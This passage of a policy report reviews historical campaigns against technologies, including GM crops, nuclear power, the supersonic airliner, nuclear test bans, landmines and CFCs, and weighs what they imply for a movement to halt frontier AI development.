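GM crops contain genes that scientists have added or changed, usually to help the plants survive weedkiller or resist insects. European shoppers did not object at first. In the summer of 1996, a tomato paste that the British firm Zeneca sold in cans labelled "genetically altered" outsold its competitors, according to *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich 2018).

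Opposition to GM food then rose quickly, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece between 1996 and 1999. Part of the cause was a scandal unrelated to GM food. In March 1996, after ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. As a result, many people stopped trusting officials who said other food was safe.

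The European campaign against genetically modified crops did not need large crowds. Groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth lobbied officials, leafleted supermarkets and blocked ships, and some activists destroyed test crops. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, partly because companies had to pay to protect the sites.

Supermarkets did much of the commercial damage to GM food in Europe. In March 1998 Iceland, a British chain, said it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food, and nearly every large European chain followed. According to Mohorčich, the decision spread because a few powerful chains dominated European food retailing and competed on quality, so none wanted to be the last to sell GM food. They could also buy non-GM ingredients from existing suppliers. Food processors had to meet the supermarkets' demands, grain traders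 had to meet the processors', and farmers, including some outside Europe, stopped planting GM seed because they might not be able to sell the harvest. In *Fighting "Frankenfoods"*, Schurman (2004) calls the structure of the industry a primary reason for the movement's success.

Companies needed EU permission for each GM product, and national authorities could object or ask for more data. Meanwhile, activists supplied sympathetic officials in Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg with scientific papers and experts. By 1998 there were so many requests for data that approvals had stopped. In June 1999 five governments, including France's, said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules, and together they had enough votes to do it. No law created this moratorium, and the EU later denied that it had existed.

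It is hard to divide the credit between demonstrators and supermarkets. Several countries had banned EU-approved GM crops in 1997, before the supermarket chain Iceland made its announcement, so the supermarkets did not start the political reaction. But their decision let governments restrict GM food without emptying shelves.

American activists had the same target but achieved much less. They persuaded food companies to drop GM potatoes, but by 2006 almost 90% of the American soya crop was genetically modified. Mohorčich notes that American retailers had less power over their suppliers than European ones. American consumers had also been less hostile to GM food to begin with and had not been through the mad cow scandal, so the comparison does not prove that supermarkets caused the different outcomes.

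Protest can also change decisions inside a company. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug firms, found that an earlier campaign against biotechnology weakened the executives who favoured the technology and divided senior managers. Some firms then shifted investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany, but others did not, because the effect depended on how each firm made decisions.

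The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the European restrictions on biotech products at the World Trade Organization in 2003. In September 2006 a panel found that the EU had maintained a moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case summary from the US trade representative's office. The panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products in dispute, and that national bans on approved products were not based on proper risk assessments. It rejected most of the other complaints.

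By then the moratorium was over. Just Food reported that the European Commission had approved a GM sweet maize from the Swiss company Syngenta in 2004 after member states deadlocked, which is why many accounts date the moratorium from 1998 to 2004. Canada and Argentina later settled. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008 but suspended the case a month later.

The ruling did little to get GM crops into European fields. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON810, is approved for cultivation in the EU, according to *Spain*, a report by Guerrero (2025) for the US agriculture department. In 2024 farmers grew it on about 70,000 hectares, nearly all in Spain, according to the French food safety agency Anses. Worldwide, GM crops covered a record 216 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025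 Global GM Crop Data*. That is more than five times the area in 1999. Europe also kept importing GM animal feed, and Spain is a major user of it.

The EU has now started to relax its rules. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a regulation that exempts some gene-edited plants from most GM law if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that plants with more extensive changes will still need authorisation, and that countries may still ban their cultivation. Political opposition to GM food therefore lasted more than twenty years, far longer than the formal block on approvals.

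### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a better test of protest's effect, because many countries planned reactors at about the same time and their opponents used similar tactics. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, compared 18 rich democracies up to the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. He estimated the share of each country's intended reactors that never opened or had to close, excluding those that closed for purely technical or economic reasons. He then checked which national features were associated with a high share.

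The strength of an anti-nuclear movement did not correlate significantly with its outcome. One of the strongest movements, in France, achieved almost nothing, while movements of moderate strength in Denmark, Ireland and Norway kept nuclear power out. Success was most closely linked to division among politicians. Movements also did better where the public disliked nuclear power and where the country had no reactors yet.

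Political institutions also mattered in countries where reactors already existed or were under construction. Kolb scored countries on six features, including federalism, a second parliamentary chamber, referendums and strong courts, each giving opponents another place to block a decision. Among these 14 countries, movements generally did better in those with high scores, such as West Germany, Switzerland, Italy and the United States.

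These results come from a small sample in which several of the factors overlap. The measure also overstates the movements' success, because it includes planned reactors that companies dropped when electricity demand grew more slowly than forecast. But Kolb's finding about size is unlikely to be wishful thinking, since he worked for a foundation that supports protest movements.

The same tactics could lead to different results in West Germany and France. On 18 February 1975, about 300 people, mostly middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, stopped work on a reactor at Wyhl, in south-west Germany. Police cleared the site, but several thousand protesters took it back within days and held it for most of the year. Stephen Milder writes on the Environment & Society Portal that people in the region had been protesting against reactors for four years and had already occupied two other sites. Activists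 who tried to copy the occupation elsewhere lacked that preparation and faced police who had learned from Wyhl.

In March 1975 a court in Freiburg, West Germany, withdrew an order that had let construction of a nuclear plant at Wyhl continue during a legal challenge. Two years later it banned construction because of design flaws, not public opposition, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. A higher court overturned the ban in 1982, but by then the state government was losing interest, and the plant was never built.

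At Brokdorf, in the north, 10,000 people tried to occupy a reactor site in late 1976 and fought the police. They failed, and the reactor opened ten years later. But the fighting put nuclear power on the national agenda and divided the two parties in the federal government. Parliament had also just amended the law to allow nuclear plants only with every safety precaution that science and technology made possible, which gave courts more room to rule on whether a reactor was safe enough. The authorities issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982.

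Delay also made reactors more expensive. Kolb cites an estimate that German nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour instead of 14.7 without court delays and changes in safety requirements. The difference probably overstates the effect of the protests, since regulators would have tightened some rules anyway.

Large protests in France did not stop the country's nuclear power programme. Some 20,000 people went to Creys-Malville, the site of an experimental reactor, in July 1976. Between 40,000 and 60,000 came a year later, when one demonstrator died in a battle with police. Opponents also sued over more than 14 planned plants between 1975 and 1981, but courts dismissed or rejected nearly all the cases. France had no atomic energy law for judges to interpret, so lawsuits could challenge little except faulty procedure. The Socialist opposition was divided, and the state,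 which owned the electricity company, had committed itself to a huge building programme after the 1973 oil crisis. After winning the 1981 election, President François Mitterrand cancelled one project, at Plogoff in Brittany, but left the programme almost intact.

Violence damaged the French movement much more than the German one. Chenoweth expects violence to hurt campaigns, which fits Creys-Malville better than Brokdorf. But German opponents also had lawsuits under way and soon had a Green party taking votes from the governing parties, so the fighting may have contributed little to what followed.

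Austria went furthest, rejecting a reactor it had already built. The plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, had cost the equivalent of about €1 billion and had all its permits, and the strongest argument for opening it was that the country could not waste the money, according to PLAGE, an Austrian anti-nuclear group. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum he expected to win and linked the result to his political future. On 5 November 1978, voters rejected the plant by 1,606,308 to 1,576,839, a margin of 29,469, according to *The Year 1978*, a history on the plant's website.

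Kolb thinks opponents of Austria's Zwentendorf nuclear plant would have lost the vote if leading conservatives had not campaigned for a No, although the conservatives' party officially took no side. The movement was large, but probably not as large as some accounts suggest. Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf* gives one campaign group up to half a million members, nearly 7% of the population, while Kolb rates Austrian mobilisation as only moderate. Kreisky stayed in office, and his party kept looking for ways to open the plant until Chernobyl, according to the House of Austrian History.

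Germany took much longer. The Greens joined the national government in 1998, and it agreed a nuclear phase-out with the power companies in 2000. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan six months later, about 250,000 people, by the organisers' count, marched in four German cities. Merkel, who was also facing a difficult state election, closed eight reactors and restored the phase-out. The last three reactors shut in April 2023, 48 years after the occupation at Wyhl.

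Other countries have become more open to nuclear power, especially since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised the price of gas. In 2025 Belgium repealed its 2003 phase-out law, and the Swiss government proposed lifting a ban on new reactors that voters had approved in 2017. Italy, which gave up nuclear power after a referendum in 1987, drafted a law to bring it back. Sweden has dropped its limit on the number of reactors, and France has scrapped a target to cut nuclear power to half of its electricity. Even Denmark began studying modern reactors in 2025.

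Germany would find it harder to return to nuclear power, because companies have begun dismantling the plants. AI developers could restart training much more easily, within months of a change of government, unless the halt had destroyed their chips or locked them away.

### The American supersonic airliner

The campaign against the supersonic airliner was smaller and quicker. President Kennedy launched the project in 1963, and Boeing won the contract to design a plane that would fly at nearly three times the speed of sound. The federal government agreed to pay most of the development costs because manufacturers would not take the risk.

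The main objection was the sonic boom, the bang that people on the ground hear when a plane passes faster than sound. In 1964 the government tested public tolerance by flying military jets over Oklahoma City for six months, causing 1,253 booms. By the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the noise.

In 1967 William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. It had only a few thousand members and relied mainly on newspaper advertisements, letters and briefing material for journalists and politicians. Environmental groups such as the Sierra Club joined the campaign in 1970. About 20 million Americans, roughly 10% of the population, took part in the first Earth Day that April, but the events covered pollution in general and many took place in schools. Earth Day probably helped the campaign by showing politicians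 that protecting the environment had become popular.

Money mattered at least as much. The plane would have had to slow down over land, which made it less likely that airlines could run it at a profit. Prominent economists from left and right, including Paul Samuelson and Milton Friedman, opposed the subsidy. In March 1971 the House of Representatives narrowly refused further funding, and the Senate did the same by 51 to 46. The project would have survived the Senate vote if three senators had switched sides, so the noise, the cost and the campaign could each have been decisive.

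Opponents had a big advantage because the project needed new public money every year. They did not have to pass a ban, and a president who strongly supported the plane could not save it without Congress.

Supporters of the American supersonic airliner had warned that foreign competitors would take the market if Congress stopped funding it. Britain and France finished Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service and they never paid back their development costs. The Soviet equivalent carried passengers for about seven months. Congress had given up very little by ending the American program, though it could not be sure of that in 1971.

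The Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973. In 2025 an American start-up flew a supersonic test plane, and later that year, in June, President Trump ordered the agency to lift the ban.

### What frontier AI has in common with these cases

Four conditions helped the successful campaigns: a visible local harm, a cheap substitute, a decision that opponents could block, and little fear of a foreign rival.

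| Case | Visible local harm | Cheap substitute | Decision opponents could block | Strategic rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops in Europe | Feared, not demonstrated | Ordinary crops | EU approvals, supermarket orders | Weak |
| Nuclear power in West Germany | Reactors near homes and farms | Coal | Licences, court rulings | Weak |
| Nuclear power in France | Reactors near homes and farms | Little domestic fuel | Almost none | Weak, but the state wanted energy independence |
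| US supersonic airliner | Sonic booms | Ordinary jets | Yearly funding votes | Moderate, mostly over prestige and sales |
| Frontier AI | Data centres, but not loss of control | Existing AI systems, in part | No general licence for training | Strong |

GM crops are the most encouraging precedent for stopping a technology without proof of harm. The public turned against them within three years, though nobody had shown that eating them made people ill. But a food scandal helped the campaigners, and everybody ate the product, whereas loss of control over AI is a more abstract fear.

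Frontier AI partly meets the condition that a cheap substitute exists. If developers stopped training more capable systems, people could keep using the ones they have, so a hospital or a law firm would lose nothing at first. The developers and their investors would lose a great deal, and unlike the supermarkets, they have no alternative product to sell. A substitute may also matter less than it seems. Kolb found no clear relationship between how heavily a country relied on imported energy and how hard it was for protesters to influence.

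The biggest disadvantage for opponents of frontier AI is how few decisions they can block. American companies do not need a general federal licence for a training run, and they pay for their largest projects mostly with private money, so Congress cannot stop them by voting down a subsidy. The United States has the federalism, strong courts and second chamber that helped anti-nuclear campaigners, but courts can enforce a safety rule only if one exists, and West German campaigners benefited from a law already in force. Opponents in China have far fewer ways to influence policy than anti-nuclear campaigners had in France in the 1970s.

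Kolb's finding that preventing a technology is easier than getting it abandoned also suggests that a halt would be hard to achieve. Developers have built frontier systems and are spending huge sums on their successors, so the closest comparison is countries where campaigners tried to stop new reactors when others were already running. They faced a harder task than campaigners in Denmark or Ireland, though some succeeded.

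The biggest difference between these cases and frontier AI is rivalry between countries. West Germany did not give France power over it by leaving a reactor unbuilt, and going without GM maize did not put Europe in danger from American farmers. But governments in Washington and Beijing worry that the other side's AI could give it a military advantage. Congress did cancel the supersonic airliner while the Soviet Union was building one, but that was a passenger plane that might have lost money.

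### Movements that stopped nothing

These cases are famous partly because the opponents won something, and Dworschak found a similar problem in NAVCO. Kolb criticises earlier research for concentrating on strong or successful movements, and his own sample partly corrects for this by including failures. By his account, the movements in Belgium, Britain, Canada, France and Japan failed, and those in Finland and Sweden had limited success. Five of the 18 countries in his sample never ran a commercial reactor. He left out eight other democracies for lack of good studies in English, but five of those have never had a nuclear power station either, so the omission probably does not exaggerate how common it was for countries to go without one.

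Even that sample covers only one technology, which scholars chose because so many people had opposed it. Researchers have no list of every technology that people have protested against, so nobody can say how often such movements succeed. Many have failed. English textile workers smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816, but mill owners kept installing it. Victorian campaigners fought compulsory smallpox vaccination for decades and won exemptions for objectors, but doctors kept vaccinating until they had eradicated the disease.

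## Have movements ever won an international ban or moratorium?

Movements have helped win several international bans, including those on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, commercial whaling, mining in Antarctica and anti-personnel landmines. None of these bans made rival great powers give up a technology they considered decisive. Some did not bind the great powers, and others covered activities they could replace or had never started.

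The campaigns most like the one for an AI halt were against weapons, and they began before nuclear weapons existed. In February 1932 women's organisations brought petitions with more than 8 million signatures to a disarmament conference in Geneva, where governments discussed restricting bombers, tanks and submarines. Germany walked out in October 1933 and rearmed, and the conference produced no agreement.

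### The campaign against nuclear tests

In early 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive fallout landed on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of them died. Within about a year more than 30 million people in Japan, roughly a third of the population, had signed petitions against nuclear weapons, but the testing continued. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 bombs in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

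Protest groups formed in many countries. By its own count, Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) drew more than 100,000 people to its biggest rallies of the early 1960s, about 0.2% of the population. These crowds were well below the 3.5% rule's threshold, but officials noticed the change in opinion behind them. President Eisenhower complained to his advisers in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The historian Lawrence Wittner quotes Eisenhower's secretary of state warning that the political losses from further tests would outweigh "the slight military gains" (*From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World*, Foreign Policy In Focus).

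The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958, and in August Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three governments hurried through more tests in September and October before they began to observe the moratorium.

The moratorium on nuclear testing is the closest historical counterpart to a pause in AI development, because rivals suspended the work without waiting for a treaty, even though their generals thought it vital. It lasted 34 months. The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories pressed for a return to testing, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, faced similar pressure from his military. He resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over the status of Berlin, and the two sides tested more than 200 weapons by the end of 1962. Even before the Soviet tests, a Gallup poll in July 1961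 found that the American public favoured testing by two to one, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

Talks on a permanent ban had meanwhile stalled over inspections. Instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. They first asked for 20 visits a year, then eight or ten, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five. Khrushchev would accept three at most. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the agreement, which made inspections unnecessary, and finished in 12 days. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

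### Who deserves the credit for 1963?

Wittner gives the movement much of the credit for the test ban. In a talk at the Wilson Center, he argued that each of three waves of anti-nuclear activism led directly to changes in government policy. He also stresses the role of Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had co-founded SANE, the main American group against testing. Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and 1963 and helped write Kennedy's conciliatory speech that restarted the talks. But Cousins was useful because both leaders would meet him, which is a different kind of influence from mass protest.

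The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) that protest can put an issue on the agenda and help a treaty through the Senate, but has little effect on what negotiators agree in between. Eisenhower, for example, was open to arms control but preferred other proposals, and protest at home and abroad made his government put limits on nuclear testing first.

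Declassified documents show other motives. Kennedy feared as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he hoped a ban would isolate China, which was close to its first bomb. The Soviet leaders had quarrelled with China and worried about a West German bomb. Then the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both sides. These motives explain the treaty's timing, in 1963, better than the protests do, since campaigners had been demanding a ban for years. But without the protests, there might have been no test ban talks for the crisis to revive.

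The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests above ground, which was a gain for public health, but it did not end the arms race. Burr and Montford think it even helped the superpowers to develop weapons, because it made underground testing routine. The United States carried out more than half of all its nuclear tests after 1963. France and China refused to sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

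In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer describes how American involvement with the nuclear issue fell to a low level between the treaty and the late 1970s. People had protested because of fallout, which the treaty removed without removing the bombs. An AI agreement that dealt only with the harms people notice most, such as job losses, could reduce support for a halt in the same way.

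Protest also preceded the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against missiles. In the late 1960s, residents of several American cities objected to plans to base nuclear-armed interceptors nearby, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of blocking the programme. But both governments also doubted that the defences would work against a large attack, and both kept their missiles.

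States did not agree to ban all nuclear tests until 1996. Before then, a movement in Kazakhstan collected more than a million signatures in 1989 and helped to close the main Soviet test site two years later. The 1996 treaty has 179 ratifications, according to an anniversary article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but it is still not in force. The US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, China has not ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

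The biggest nuclear powers have nonetheless refrained from test explosions since the 1990s. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international doctors' group that campaigns for disarmament, links this restraint to continued public pressure. Stopping was also easier for the United States than it would have been for a new nuclear power, because it had already carried out more than 1,000 tests and could use the data in computer simulations.

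But the restraint may not last. In late 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Two arms control specialists, Lewis and Stein (2025), could not establish in their podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* whether he meant explosions. According to Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing.

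### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, published a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Both rivals would stop at the same time, at roughly equal strength, and leave reductions for later. No earlier campaign had asked for anything so similar to an AI halt.

The nuclear freeze was very popular in the United States. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that nearly a million people, about 0.4% of the American population, rallied in New York on 12 June 1982, and that petitions for a freeze gathered 2.3 million signatures. That autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour and 20% against.

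The nuclear freeze movement in the United States failed to win a freeze, although large majorities told pollsters that they wanted one. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Republican-controlled Senate defeated a similar one. The Democrats adopted the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Ronald Reagan won 49 states. Too few of the freeze's supporters based their vote on it to decide a presidential election.

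Reagan did change course in smaller ways. He had wanted to put off talks with Moscow until he had finished modernising American weapons, but Knopf found that pressure from the movement led him to start them sooner. Knopf also tested the wider pattern statistically in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), and concluded that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War. He had taken part in the freeze movement as a student, but his conclusions are more modest than most campaigners'. *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty*, by the activist group NuclearBan.US, takes a harsher view than he does. It argues that American nuclear policy did not change at all between 1981 and 1984, and gives more credit to boycotts of weapons companies.

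### The Euromissiles

The protests in Western Europe had a more definite target, NATO's December 1979 decision to station new American nuclear missiles there unless the Soviet Union agreed to limit its own medium-range missiles. NATO planned to deploy 108 Pershing II and 464 cruise missiles, according to Time's *A peace movement peacefully masses against missiles*. In October 1981 about 250,000 people marched in Bonn and a similar number in London, by CND's account.

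The marches peaked two years later, just before the missiles were due. German History in Documents and Images' *1 Million People Demonstrate against NATO's Dual-Track Decision (October 22, 1983)* puts the West German turnout at more than a million, or 1.6% of the population, while Time's figure was about 700,000. An estimated 500,000 people marched through The Hague, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. Organisers claimed 400,000 in Brussels.

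The Dutch march amounted to about 3.5% of the population and the Belgian one to about 4%. Both governments still agreed to take the missiles. Belgium accepted its first ones in March 1985. The Dutch government kept postponing its decision, agreed in November 1985 to take 48, and never received any because a treaty came first. The 3.5% rule does not cover campaigns over policy, but the two marches show that a single crowd of that size does not necessarily settle a question of defence.

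In West Germany, Chancellor Helmut Kohl had already won an election in March 1983 on a promise to go ahead with the missile deployment. Protesters tried to blockade the American air base at Ramstein and the defence ministry in Bonn. Both attempts failed because too few people took part, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *European peace protesters, buoyed by weekend marches, aim to keep momentum*. The first missiles arrived in November.

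Four years later, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 by 1991, according to the think tank Brookings (2016). More than two-thirds of these were Soviet.

The terms closely resembled what the marchers had demanded. In 1981 Reagan had proposed that neither side should have such missiles, an offer known as the zero option. According to History News Network, Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the activist Mary Kaldor that evening that the idea came from the protesters' banners. The administration made the offer largely to weaken the protests, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

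Wittner thinks the movement then won over Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. Gorbachev met Western activists often and said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. Wittner also points to Reagan, who began saying in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. A book by the historian Henry Maar reaches similar conclusions about Reagan, according to *Freeze!*, a sympathetic review from the Arms Control Association. But Wittner goes too far when he writes that the two countries had stopped developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, and the US Navy was still installing a new submarine missile.

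The rival explanation is that NATO's missiles led to the treaty. Kieninger writes that NATO based its decision on the premise that lasting arms control had to start with an arms build-up. The Soviet Union gave up its missiles after the Americans had installed theirs, and might have seen no reason to bargain if the protesters had stopped the deployment. In that case, the movement would have been an obstacle to the treaty it later celebrated. But Gorbachev had other reasons to want a deal, including a failing economy, so it is unclear whether he needed the pressure from the missiles.

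West Germany offers the best evidence that a defeated movement can still matter. In August 1987 Kohl agreed to give up 72 old Pershing IA missiles that were holding up the INF Treaty, three months after insisting that they were not negotiable. Gassert, in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace*, shows that Kohl faced a likely majority against him in parliament, bad results in state elections and the prospect of new blockades. Years of argument had moved German opinion towards the movement's position, although its marches had shrunk.

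But relations with Moscow had changed too. In a September 1983 survey, 53% of West Germans felt anxious about a threat from the East, and four years later 63% saw no such threat. Gassert leaves open how much of this change in mood came from the movement and how much from Gorbachev.

Many activists did not feel they had won. A campaigner writing in The Nation recalls meeting German Greens who were confused by the INF Treaty because they had lost the fight over missile deployment. The treaty lasted 31 years. The United States left in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that China had never been a party.

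### Weapons bans without the great powers

The campaign against landmines won a complete ban in five years with few marches. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six organisations founded in 1992, relied on survivors' testimony, lobbying and press coverage. It also benefited from publicity when Diana, Princess of Wales, visited an Angolan minefield in January 1997.

UN talks on landmines had produced little because every state had a veto. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed those talks. In October 1996 he invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a finished treaty, and 122 countries did. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

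The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning landmines. The United States stopped exporting mines for 32 years, until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*. Russia has used mines heavily in Ukraine.

Russia's neighbours then began to leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine has tried to suspend its membership during the war, which Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey, considers unlawful. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human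 Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The treaty still has 162 members, but the ban has been weakest where a member faces an armed rival that has not joined.

Campaigners used the same approach against nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 governments voted for a treaty banning them, which came into force in 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and the treaty has not removed any warheads. Knopf notes that its supporters expected those states to stay out and hoped instead to strengthen the norm against the weapons, so calling the treaty a failure on its own terms is unfair.

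The case closest to AI in subject matter is the campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition, started in 2013, and governments began discussing these weapons in Geneva the following year, in the same UN forum that the landmine campaigners had abandoned. The talks there were still going on in the autumn of 2026 (Fruet, 2026, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*). Sympathetic governments could leave the forum as Axworthy did, but a treaty made that way would probably lack the United States and Russia, which have resisted binding rules.

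### Whales and Antarctica

Environmental campaigners have done better at binding powerful states, because they asked for less. In 1972 a UN conference called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling, and from 1975 Greenpeace activists put small boats between Soviet harpoons and whales. Their rallies drew thousands of people rather than hundreds of thousands. The campaign achieved most inside the International Whaling Commission, which set catch limits, by encouraging countries that did not hunt whales to join. In July 1982 the commission voted by 25 to 7 for a moratorium, just over the three-quarters it needed.

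The commission's rules let members opt out by objecting, and Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union did. The United States, which had closed its last whaling station in 1971 and had no industry left to protect, threatened to cut Japan's fishing rights in American waters. Japan withdrew its objection, and the Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling in 1987. Norway resumed it in 1993, Iceland in 2006 and Japan in 2019, after leaving the commission. Even so, hunters now kill fewer than 2,000 whales a year, compared with tens of thousands in the 1960s. But whale stocks had collapsed and cheaper oils had replaced whale oil well before the vote, so the industry was already dying.

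The ban on mining in Antarctica covered an industry that did not exist, because nobody had found a deposit worth the cost of digging it out of the ice. In 1988 governments finished negotiating rules that would have allowed mining under supervision. Environmental groups had campaigned for years to protect the continent, Greenpeace had set up a base there, and the French explorer Jacques Cousteau gathered more than a million signatures in France. Two oil spills in early 1989, one of them off Antarctica, helped their case. Australia and France refused to sign the rules, which could not take effect without them, and in October 1991 governments signed a ban instead. It binds the United States, Russia and China, and it has held.

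### A treaty defeated and a treaty without limits

In 2012 a movement defeated an international agreement within six months. The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) would have set common rules against piracy, and opponents feared it would lead to censorship of the internet. Demonstrations began in Poland in January, tens of thousands of people marched across Europe on 11 February, and petitions gathered more than 2 million signatures. On 4 July the European Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39. The United States had already signed, but only Japan ever ratified ACTA, and it never took effect.

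The protesters succeeded because they needed only one institution to say no, whereas a campaign for a halt needs every leading state to sign a treaty.

The climate strikes of September 2019 were far larger, with organisers counting 7.6 million participants worldwide over a week, about 0.1% of humanity. Several governments, including Britain's and New Zealand's, adopted more ambitious targets around that time, but no new treaty bound the big emitters to cut. The existing one, the 2015 Paris Agreement, lets each country choose its own target, and the United States left it for the second time in January 2026. The marchers wanted emissions to fall, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 37 billion tonnes in 2019 to about 38 billion in 2025, though they might have grown faster without the strikes.

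### Bans that needed little protest

PauseAI cites the bans on blinding lasers and on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as proof that a treaty can stop a technology. The bans do show that, but neither came from a mass movement, so they are weak evidence that one could win such a treaty.

In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, after several years of work by the Red Cross, Sweden and human rights groups. The United States, Russia and China later joined the ban. Their armies had hardly begun to field such weapons and kept their lasers for aiming and measuring distance.

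CFCs were a much bigger business, with uses from refrigerators to spray cans. Two chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy ozone, and some American consumers gave up aerosols, but there were no large marches. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. By 1986 substitutes were on the way, and DuPont, the largest producer, began to support international controls. Governments agreed to limits in Montreal in 1987. Every country has since joined the agreement, and production has almost ended. This is the most successful ban of all, and it was easier to achieve because the industry could sell the replacements.

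Human cloning is a weaker precedent than campaigners sometimes suppose. Many countries banned it after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. Attempts at a worldwide treaty failed because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration. Nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists, but cloning one would bring a country no wealth or military power.

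Biological weapons looked useful to generals, but President Nixon renounced them in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap alternative. Scientists had criticised the weapons and there was opposition to chemical warfare in Vietnam, but there was no mass campaign on the scale of the nuclear protests. The 1972 treaty banning the weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

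### Rival great powers and decisive technologies

The table gives the time from the start of organised campaigning, or of serious public alarm, to the agreement.

| Case | Mobilisation | What states gave up | Leading states bound? | Time taken | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament conference, 1932–34 | Over 8 million signatures | Nothing | No | No agreement | – |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Over 30 million signatures in Japan | All tests, for a time | No, voluntary | 4 years | 34 months |
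| Partial test ban, 1963 | Same movement; rallies of about 100,000 | Tests above ground, underwater and in space | US, USSR and Britain, not France or China | 9 years | Yes, among the three |
| Missile defence treaty, 1972 | Local protests | Nationwide missile defences | US and USSR | About 4 years | 30 years |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Little | Biological weapons | US and USSR | About 4 years | USSR cheated |
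| Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | Nearly 1 million in New York (0.4%) | Nothing | No | No agreement | – |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | About 1 million in West Germany (1.6%), 500,000 in the Netherlands (3.5%) | One class of missile | US and USSR | 8 years | 31 years |
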